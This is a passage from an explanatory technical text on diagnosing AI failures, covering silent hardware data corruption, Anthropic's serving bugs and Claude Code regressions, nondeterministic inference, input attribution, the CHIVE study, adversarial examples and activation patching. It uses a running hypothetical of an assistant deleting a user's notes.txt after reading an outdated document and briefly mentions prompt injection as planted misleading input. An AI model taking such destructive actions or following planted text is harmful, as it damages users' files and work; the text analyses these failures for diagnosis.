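In that last experiment, the loss on every faulty machine looked almost identical to the loss on its healthy partner, but their weights steadily diverged. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift quickly. The weights on most machines drifted at similar rates, although some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that an error mainly triggers the drift by pushing training onto a slightly different path, and that further training then widens the gap.

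A hardware fault can change a model's weights without making the model worse. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one of these sets, CosmosQA, the model trained on the healthy machine scored 90.8%. Shuffling the training data differently, still on healthy hardware, gave a score of 89.5% and changed 6.7% of the answers. Most of the faulty machines changed the result no more than this reshuffling did. But on one faulty machine, the loss spiked near the end of training and the model scored zero. The same machine produced a good model on another set of questions.

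These experiments may exaggerate the danger, because each model trained entirely on a faulty machine, whereas a real cluster might have one bad machine among thousands. But they may also understate it, because comparing results at every step slowed the machines down, and at least one of them made fewer errors as a result.

Faulty machines are also hard to obtain, so other researchers simulate the faults. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU and recorded the patterns of wrong values. They then injected these patterns into 7,664 complete training runs of two small models, with 124 million and 355 million weights, and judged the results by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Between 57% and 76% of the runs ended within 1% of the normal value, and errors in up to 1% of training steps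 made no detectable difference. With an error at every step, the median run in one 16-bit format reached a perplexity of 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but the worst 5% of those runs ended at 192 or higher.

In some of the damaged runs, the loss spiked and then recovered, while in others it spiked and kept getting worse. Some runs settled at too high a loss without triggering an alarm. In the runs that were hardest to detect, the loss looked normal throughout while the weights drifted. After such a run, the larger model had near-normal perplexity but scored lower than the fault-free model on two language tests. Drift was therefore harmful here, whereas most of the drifting models in Ma and colleagues' question-answering experiment were as good as the healthy one. This may be because Tyagi and colleagues trained their models from scratch with a recurring fault, which had much longer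 to do damage than it would in a short period of extra training.

Watching the loss can also mislead because the errors that disturb it most at first are not always the ones that last. Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 values at a time in 1% of training steps. Errors in the part of attention that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on barely moved the loss at first, but they left some of the largest deviations at the end. Errors in most other parts of the model caused bigger jumps that later training largely erased. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits and found that calculating the gradients was far more sensitive to errors than calculating the model's output. The two studies injected such different amounts of damage that we can't tell from them which part of training most needs protection. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*,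 a study on real faulty hardware, found that the harm also depends strongly on how stable the training is.

Engineers who catch an error during training can often repair it quickly. Altenbernd and colleagues wrote a program that checked for suspicious changes to the weights and repeated the latest step whenever it found one. Injected faults had raised the final loss of their smallest model from 3.50 to 3.61. Repeating the steps brought it back to 3.50 and added only about 1% to the training time. The researchers switched the fault off during each repeat, which made the test easier to pass.

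Once the training program has saved corrupted weights, however, replacing the chip no longer helps. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault that shows up in the loss only once in 10,000 steps will contaminate ten or more checkpoints. If the finished model then misbehaves, in a swap test the failure will follow the weights onto every healthy machine. The engineer will correctly attribute the failure to the weights but may never learn that a chip damaged them. To show that, the engineer would have to replay the training on healthy hardware from a checkpoint saved before the damage. Finding the damage inside the weights is a separate problem.

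### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

Faults in the serving software do no such lasting damage, but finding them can still take weeks. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, and Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three bugs, none of them caused by a defective chip.

The first bug, a routing error, began on 5 August. It sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming option that would let the model read up to a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers sent many more to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a long run of bad answers while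 others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted.

The second bug was a configuration error that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. As a result, some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

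The third bug's history goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU version of the software sometimes lost the most probable token when they set the model to always choose it. The software calculated probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler had converted some of the operations to a more precise 32-bit format to make them faster. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4005. In bfloat16 both round to about 0.4004, so they tie, but in the 32-bit format the second is higher. Two operations that should agree on the most probable token can then disagree, and the token can drop out. The engineers added a workaround.

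In late August 2025 they rewrote this part of the code to remove the mismatch, and took out the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in an operation that quickly approximates which tokens are most probable. The approximation should have been inaccurate only about very unlikely tokens, but it returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that a server processes together).

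This bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3. They could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as well. They then replaced the approximation with an exact method, which had become fast enough to use.

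Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem for several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one wrong token may not change a test score. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The company also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which are especially poor at detecting a fault that affects few requests.

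Suppose a model normally fails 30% of test questions, but 50% when its requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only to 30.16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, engineers would need about 1.3 million questions before the change and as many after it. If 16% are misrouted, the failure rate rises to 33.2%, and they would need about 3,300 questions each time. But if they compared the two kinds of server directly, they would need only about 90 questions on each. A record of which server handled each request can therefore be more useful than a very large evaluation. Anthropic said it would also run evaluations continuously on its production systems, where they can catch such routing errors.

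### Different answers from healthy machines

Identical requests can also produce different outputs when nothing is broken, even with random sampling switched off so that the software always picks the most probable token. This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can add 1,000, 4 and 4 and get either 1,000 or 1,010. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

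Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects the common explanation that the order changes because a chip's cores work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times. Running the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time, and the operations that produce a language model's output normally don't depend on which core finishes first.

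The main reason, according to Thinking Machines Lab, is that the batch size varies. When a server has many requests to process, each core can compute whole sums. When it has few, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine their partial results, which changes the order of the additions. A user's output can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, although nothing from their requests enters the answer.

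The numerical differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. A change in the last digit can then make the other token the more probable one, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token. In one test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). When the researchers used versions of the operations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs matched. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the number and version of the GPUs can also change answers. The effect was largest in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so an early difference has more text over which to grow.

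This makes a swap test harder to interpret. If an engineer moves a request to another machine and the bad answer goes away, the first chip may have been faulty, or the second machine may have processed the request in a different batch. Ordinary differences can be larger than the effect of a real fault. When Zheng and colleagues trained the same model on 128 healthy GPUs instead of 64, the loss changed more than it did when they put a faulty GPU into the group of 64.

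An engineer can deal with this by comparing failure rates over many runs on each machine, under similar load. Or they can fix the order of every operation, so that healthy machines produce results identical to the last bit and a single mismatch is evidence of a fault. Zheng and colleagues did this for training with a system called SDCHunter. After a suspicious event, SDCHunter goes back to the last checkpoint, splits the cluster in two and gives both halves the same data. It compares short numerical fingerprints of the values that pass between groups of chips, which narrows the search to one group. It then replays the computation again, comparing that group with a healthy one layer by layer until it finds the first wrong value and the GPU that produced it. The system has identified 40 defective GPUs, and fixing the order of operations slowed training by less than 0.01%.

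Holding every condition constant can also hide the fault. Anthropic's approximation bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, so a test that always used the same size could have missed it. When Zheng and colleagues added heavy monitoring to two defective GPUs, both made fewer errors, probably because the monitoring changed the timing of their work. It is therefore best to reproduce the failure under its original conditions first, then remove sources of variation one at a time.

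### Signs of a fault below the model

Several signs should make an investigator suspect the chips or the serving software before the weights or the prompt. Each sign also has another possible explanation, sometimes one that involves no fault.

| Sign, with the same weights and input | Likely fault | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Failures cluster on one machine | Defective chip, or wrong settings on that server | Routing sends that machine a different mix of requests |
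| Failures cluster on one platform | Compiler error or platform-specific code | Ordinary rounding differs between types of chip |
| Failures depend on batch size or load | Error in an operation that groups requests | Ordinary rounding also depends on batch size |
| Failures begin with a software release | Error in the new code or settings | The release also changed the harness or the prompt |
| NaNs, or characters from an unrelated script | Corrupted arithmetic or token selection | Unstable training, or a tokenizer defect |

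Comparing the quality of answers across platforms is often most useful. Rounding changes which answer a user gets, but it should not usually make answers much worse over many requests. If one platform fails twice as often as another on the same questions, and the gap persists over hundreds of runs, rounding is an unlikely explanation. Small gaps are harder to judge, particularly for reasoning models.

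Even bit-for-bit comparison cannot always distinguish hardware faults from software faults. During the monitoring at ByteDance, Lei and colleagues received an alarm that seemed to indicate a defective GPU, because repeating a calculation gave a different result. The cause was a bug in the training software, which had read invalid data and then written to the wrong part of memory. Running the same job on another GPU would help identify the cause, since a software bug should eventually appear there too, while a defect in the first GPU should not.

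A defect can also be so rare that a few clean runs don't rule it out. On one GPU that had already produced silent errors, Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. Clean test results after a restart can also be misleading. Another GPU passed all its offline tests immediately after a reboot, went back into use, and showed the same memory fault a month later.

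## Failures that come from the input

A model can fail because of the text it receives, even when the chips and serving software work correctly. These failures are often the easiest to reproduce, since anyone can edit a prompt and run it again. Deciding whether the input was at fault is harder and depends partly on the kind of input.

Corrupt input has parts missing or garbled, like the hospital records with late laboratory values that Santoro blamed for the missed sepsis cases. Misleading input contains text that someone planted to misdirect the model, as in prompt injection. Ordinary input has nothing wrong with it, and the system should have handled it. For example, a user may ask a clear question and paste in three pages of background, two of them irrelevant. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that irrelevant context can make language models perform worse. A hospital can repair its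 records, and a developer can limit what an agent does after it reads untrusted text. But users will keep pasting in irrelevant pages, so the developer has to improve the model or the harness.

### What the system should cope with

Whether the old project document or the model was at fault for the loss of notes.txt depended on what each was meant to do. Likewise, blaming any input assumes that the system was not meant to handle it.

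When an input is unlike anything in training, the same wrong answer from the same weights can be attributed differently depending on what the product was supposed to handle. Suppose a company trains a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays of adults, and a hospital gives it an infant's scan, on which it misses the disease. If the company sold the product for adults only, the hospital should not have used it on an infant. If the company sold it for all patients, the scan is ordinary input, and the fault lies in the weights, because the training data included no infants. A regulator might also require an adults-only product to recognise an infant's scan and decline to read it, in which case the product is at fault even though the hospital misused it.

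When an input is unlike anything a model has seen, it can be reasonable for the developer to promise less, but the novelty doesn't excuse a failure that the developer promised to prevent. Almost every prompt of any length is new. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different sequences of only ten tokens, and people use language models largely because they can handle sequences that nobody has written before. How new an input is also depends on how we measure similarity. An image that differs from a training image by an invisible amount in each pixel looks almost the same to a person, yet a network may classify it quite differently.

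### Claude Code in spring 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse. It traced the complaints to three separate changes, all of which it had undone or fixed by 20 April.

The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much the model thinks before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much faster answers on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed with the default, and on 7 April the company reversed its decision. The problem came from a trade-off that the company later judged to be wrong, not from a malfunction.

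The second change was meant to save users money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so that the model can refer to its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic's servers also cache recently processed text and discard it after a period of inactivity. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme case of a user who returns after an hour to a session of 900,000 tokens (InfoQ, 2026). None of that text is still cached, so the next message uses a significant part of the user's allowance. On 26 March, engineers therefore released code to delete old reasoning a single time, when a user resumed a session that had been idle for over an hour.

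Because of a bug, the code kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, it deleted even the reasoning from the current task. Users noticed that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive and chose odd tools. The deletions also caused further cache misses, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

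The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. When they later gave the faulty code and the related repositories to Opus 4.7, it found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change, made on 16 April, was a length limit. Opus 4.7 tends to be verbose, so Anthropic told it to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in final replies. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm.

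| Change | In effect | How it reached the model |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | As a setting sent alongside the text |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | As changed input, with part of the history missing |
| Length limit | 16 to 20 April | As changed input, with a new instruction in the system prompt |

Only the second and third changes altered the text that the model read. The deletions corrupted the input. The length limit was clear, and a model that obeyed it did what the developer had asked. Both problems reached the model through its input, but the fault was Anthropic's, in the harness code and the wording of the prompt.

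Engineers found the harm from the length limit through ablation, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. They used a broader set of evaluations than before the release, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Such a search can easily produce false alarms. If engineers test 30 harmless lines on ten independent evaluations, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each comparison, about 12 of the lines will appear to matter on at least one evaluation. Anthropic does not give the number of lines or test questions. The drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, and removing the line would do little harm even if the alarm was false. Anthropic also says that the line did its damage in combination with other prompt changes, so the size of the drop may depend on the rest of the prompt.

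### Measuring the effect of each part

Input attribution applies the same idea to any text a model reads. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) defines the effect of a part x̃ of the input x as d(M(x), M(x∖x̃)), where M(x) is the model's output for the whole input, M(x∖x̃) is its output without that part, and d measures how much the two outputs differ. A common choice for d is the drop in the original output's log probability when the part is removed. If an assistant deletes notes.txt with a probability of 0.30 when an outdated project document is in the prompt, and 0.01 when it isn't, the document's score is ln 0.30 − ln 0.01, or about 3.4.

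Scoring every part of a long context in this way takes one run for each part, plus one for the original. A faster method, ContextCite, removes parts in random combinations and fits a regression to the results. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that ContextCite needs the model's output probabilities, and uses a method that doesn't need access to the model's internal states. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the effect of removing each part to within a chosen error. The number of runs depends on that error, not on the number of parts.

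The text that leads an agent to take an action may appear many steps earlier. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) reveal the history to the model one step at a time and record how much each step raises the probability of the agent's final action. They then test the sentences within the most influential steps. In one case, an assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 office chair. The step that most raised the probability of this recommendation was an earlier message in which the user had ignored the assistant's advice, bought an expensive laptop, and found that it led to savings and extra income. That explanation is plausible, but the study covers only eight cases, and the researchers constructed all of them.

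They give each sentence two scores. "Drop" is how much the action's log-probability falls when the sentence is removed. "Hold" is the action's log-probability with the sentence alone, minus its log-probability with the full context. The table shows both scores for the notes.txt example. It assumes that the user's request is always present, and that the probability of deletion is 0.30 when the text is enough to cause it and 0.01 otherwise.

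| Role of the sentence | Drop | Hold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only cause | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 |
| One of two causes, either of which is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of two causes, both of which are needed | 3.4 | −3.4 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | −3.4 | −3.4 |

Qian and colleagues rank sentences by the sum. In this example, the sum places every cause above the irrelevant sentence, whereas drop alone would have missed the duplicated one. But the sum is the same whether either sentence is enough to cause the failure or both are needed. An engineer must correct both sentences in the first case but only one in the second, so it helps to look at the two scores separately.

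### Where input attribution misleads

Duplicated causes like those in the table are common in long contexts, since users repeat themselves and documents quote one another. What the model learned in training can also stand in for a deleted passage. If a document says Paris is the capital of France and the model still answers "Paris" without it, the document was unnecessary, but the model may still have used it when it was there. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) discusses this problem and describes two ways to test attribution scores: removing the top-ranked parts to see how far the probability of the answer falls, and checking whether the scores predict the effects of other deletions.

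Deletion can also produce text that nobody would write. Without its first sentence, a paragraph may contain an "it" that refers to nothing, and the model may respond to that confusion. The hold score is especially prone to this problem because the formula of Qian and colleagues keeps only the one sentence and removes everything else, including the user's request. Their first stage has a related weakness, since the first message to mention a chair will tend to make a chair recommendation more probable, whatever the message is about.

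Hooker and colleagues raised the same objection to deleting pixels from images in 2019. They retrained the network on the altered images, so that a loss of accuracy would reflect missing information more than the network's unfamiliarity with such images. Retraining a large language model for each deletion is impractical. An easier precaution is to replace a sentence with a natural one on another subject, and to try several replacements.

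Other methods estimate each part's importance from gradients instead of repeated runs. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested such methods on image classifiers by replacing trained weights with random ones. An explanation of what a network has learned should change completely after this replacement, but some popular methods still highlighted almost the same parts of the picture. Their maps had looked convincing largely because they traced the outlines of objects. Reruns with edited input are less vulnerable to this problem because they measure the model's behavior directly.

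### CHIVE

In most research on whether explanations of model behaviour are correct, the researchers planted a hint, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, wanted cases whose causes nobody knew beforehand. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt to find what causes it.

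In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its first argument, rounds down, and adds its second. With 10 and 2 as arguments, the rounded number is between 0 and 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the arguments "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses was wrong. The names "upper" and "lower" also produced the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

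CHIVE works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags anything unexpected, and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response.
3. An agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways and collects 30 new responses to each version. Another model applies the same question to all of them.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

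The researchers ran CHIVE on 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations, at about $1.90 per investigation. In one case, Gemma looked up a streamer named "xqc" whom the user had never mentioned. The name was the default value for a different tool described in the prompt, and the behaviour stopped when CHIVE changed that default. The prompt explains less in another case, where a model converting a user's code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It tended to do the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript, so the behaviour came mostly from what the model had learned about MATLAB.

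The randomNum prompt was also ordinary input. Its argument names are poor, but a competent programmer would follow the arithmetic. By that standard, the fault is in the weights, even though editing the prompt identified what triggered the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model. An agent read a transcript and estimated the chance that a given edit would change a behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They used only clear cases, in which the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15. They also removed vague explanations, edits that changed several things at once, and results that failed to reproduce, which left 1,294 questions about Gemma.

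Some agents had only the transcript, while others could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads activations, the values a network computes as it processes text. An activation oracle answers questions about them, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features. Each score below is the probability that an agent rates a randomly chosen edit that mattered above one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

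| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three agents, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The results were similar when the agents studied a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when they had more tool calls. The tools' output usually included the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely a causal connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included the connection for only three of 479 edits that had an effect. This tool also made Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, so accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from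 74% to 81% on those that did not.

The tools may still be useful despite these results. An engineer who can edit the prompt doesn't need to predict the result, and researchers want such tools mainly for questions that no clean edit can settle, such as whether a model suspected that it was being tested. The filters also favoured behaviours whose causes are easy to describe, which probably helped the agents that had only the transcript. Still, those agents were far from perfect, so the tools had room to improve on them. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive evidence. That seems right, at least until a tool does better on cases that researchers can check.

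Asking the model does not replace experiments either. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing a user's stated opinion would change its answer in every case, including those in which it would not. After training on CHIVE's experiments, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases in which the opinion had mattered and 9% of those in which it had not. But Llama-3.1-8B, when trained on data about Qwen, predicted the effects of edits on Qwen's behaviour about as well as Qwen did. Qwen had apparently learned general patterns in its behaviour, with no sign of special access to the causes.

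### Adversarial examples: bugs or features?

Sometimes people cannot see the part of the input that matters. Goodfellow and colleagues made tiny changes to the pixels of a picture of a panda, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Inputs altered slightly so that a model errs are called adversarial examples. Many researchers thought they were a sign of oddities in a particular network, or of noise it had memorised.

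Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks misclassify adversarial images because they rely on real patterns in the data. They define a feature as a number f(x) computed from an image x. If the label y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, the feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst change allowed to each image. Suppose a faint texture measures +0.1 in every dog and −0.1 in every cat. A classifier could use it to sort all the pictures correctly, but an attacker who can shift it by 0.2 can make the classifier label any dog a cat. Training rewards accuracy, so it does not discourage a network from using the texture.

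To test this, the researchers took each training picture, such as one of a dog, and altered it slightly until a trained network classified it as something else, such as a cat. They gave each picture its new label and trained a new network on the result. Every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the researchers chose the wrong labels at random. The images came from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. A normally trained network scored 95.3%. The invisible alterations must therefore have carried information about the real classes.

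Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the alterations might also contain faint traces of visible features. In the version with random labels, Goh attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of the network's 88% accuracy to such traces. This objection applies less to a second version of the experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues gave every image in a class the same wrong label. A network that relied on visible features would then learn to give wrong answers, but the network they trained still got 43.7% right.

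Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that the other kind of adversarial example also exists. Nakkiran searched for alterations that fooled one network but left ten similar networks unaffected, then tried them on a newly trained network. This is in effect a swap test on the weights:

| Method of altering the images | Fools the original network | Fools a newly trained network |
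|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% |

Changing the weights removes nearly all the failures on Nakkiran's images, so those failures were specific to one set of weights. About half the failures on the standard images remain, so their cause must be something the two networks share, such as the training data, the design or the training method. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) includes both kinds, and uses the name "adversarial bugs" only for those that exploit blind spots in particular weights.

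In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) argues that a useful pattern may be an artefact of how an instrument processes the world, rather than a real pattern or noise. A lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates a bright light, but the scene contains no streak of that shape. During a stay in Germany, Buckner got migraine auras only when cycling through a certain forest on sunny days, so the auras predicted the forest perfectly without being a feature of it.

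However, a pattern may be real even if people cannot perceive it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. So we can't dismiss what a network detects just because it means nothing to a person. Buckner suggests two tests. The first is to intervene on the pattern. Medication might stop the aura, for example, but it would not change the forest. The second is to check whether very different methods of analysis find the same pattern. Even then, the answer may depend on our purposes, since a film director can add lens flares deliberately.

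Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran something like the second test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to make images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three used no labels and included filling in hidden parts of an image. On CIFAR-10, the robust features preserved at least 79% of the accuracy achieved with the original images, whatever the training method. The non-robust features worked well with labels, but preserved only 31% under the worst of the methods without labels.

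Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training, which would make them artefacts in Buckner's sense. But they extracted these features from networks trained with labels, so their experiment would not detect different fragile patterns that other training methods may exploit. The study also weakens another result from 2019, in which Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinary training on robust features alone made a network resistant to attack. Li and colleagues found limited resistance when they used stronger attacks.

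Other researchers question how separate the two kinds of feature are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) looks instead at how networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap a little. This usually does no harm because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 200 features each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to "gibbon", although no single change is large. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also traces attacks to this overlap. On this account, the weakness is in how the weights encode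 the data, even if every feature is real.

Resolving the dispute over why the network errs would not settle whether to blame the input. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because people decide that the two pandas are the same and that a classifier should treat them alike. The maker of a system that sorts holiday photographs might reasonably promise nothing about images that someone has altered to fool it. Buckner describes stickers, some disguised as ordinary graffiti, that made a recognition system read a stop sign as a yield sign. Self-driving cars are different from photo sorters because real stop signs collect stickers and graffiti even without an attacker, so a carmaker that promises safe driving on public roads can't blame the sign for such an error.

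## Finding a fault in the trained weights

If a carmaker can't blame a road sign that its car misread, the fault must be in the car's system. When the chips and the serving software work properly, that usually means the network's weights. The weights and the input together determine the probability of every token, so some other set of weights would have avoided almost any failure. The weights also explain every correct answer. Blaming the weights for a failure is therefore correct but explains very little, which we can call the triviality problem.

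Attributing a failure to the weights becomes informative when it adds a contrast, a place or an origin. For the assistant that deletes notes.txt, a contrast would be that last month's checkpoint keeps the file in 98 runs out of 100 on the same prompt, while this month's keeps it in only 70. A place would be a small group of weights that engineers can edit to stop the deletions without changing much else. An origin would be the training examples from which the model learned to delete such files. The contrast suggests going back to the old checkpoint, the place suggests editing the weights, and the origin suggests retraining on better data.

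A contrast between checkpoints is the easiest finding to establish, because it only requires swapping in an earlier checkpoint and checking whether the failure disappears. But the earlier checkpoint must have behaved well, and the two can differ in billions of weights. The swap also doesn't show why the new weights are worse, which could be due to bad data, a badly chosen reward or a faulty chip.

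### Activation patching

To look for where a fault is in a language model, researchers use activation patching. They copy some of the model's internal values from one run into another and measure how the output changes. The model computes these values as it passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. Both blocks add their results to a list of numbers for that token, called its hidden state.

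Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version called causal tracing to find where the model GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, stores facts. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". The method has four steps:

1. In the clean run, the researchers give the model the prompt and record every hidden state, along with the probability of "Seattle".
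2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one hidden state, at one layer and one token, with its value from the clean run. The rest of the calculation continues as normal.
4. They repeat the third step for every layer and token, then average the results over many facts.

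*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one hidden state raised the probability to 0.401, the indirect effect of that state would be 0.400, or about 43% of the drop caused by the noise.

The noise in Meng and colleagues' experiment lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward blocks' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers inferred that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

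An engineer could study the deleted file in the same way, by finding two nearly identical prompts, one on which the assistant deletes notes.txt and one on which it keeps the file, and copying hidden states between the two runs. (Work on causal abstraction uses similar swaps to check whether a simpler algorithm describes a network correctly.)

Copying a clean state into a corrupted run shows what is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted state into a clean run shows what the answer depends on. If two parts of the network each carry the fact, damaging either one alone will have little effect, just as correcting only one of two misleading documents did not save notes.txt. A patched run also combines values that might never occur together on a real input, so a surprising result may come from the patching itself.

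### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Hidden states exist only while the model is running, so patching them gives only indirect evidence about the weights. Meng and colleagues therefore also edited the weights. Their method, ROME, treats one matrix W in a feed-forward block as a lookup table. The key k is the list of numbers the block computes when the model reaches the end of "Space Needle". The value v is an output that would make the model answer "Paris". ROME adds a correction to W that makes Wk = v while changing the table's other entries as little as possible.

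On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time after an edit, up from 22.2%. This seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores its facts.

Hase and colleagues tested this inference on 652 facts that the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J already knew, checking whether editing a layer worked better for the facts that tracing had located there. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, edits worked slightly less well on those facts, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

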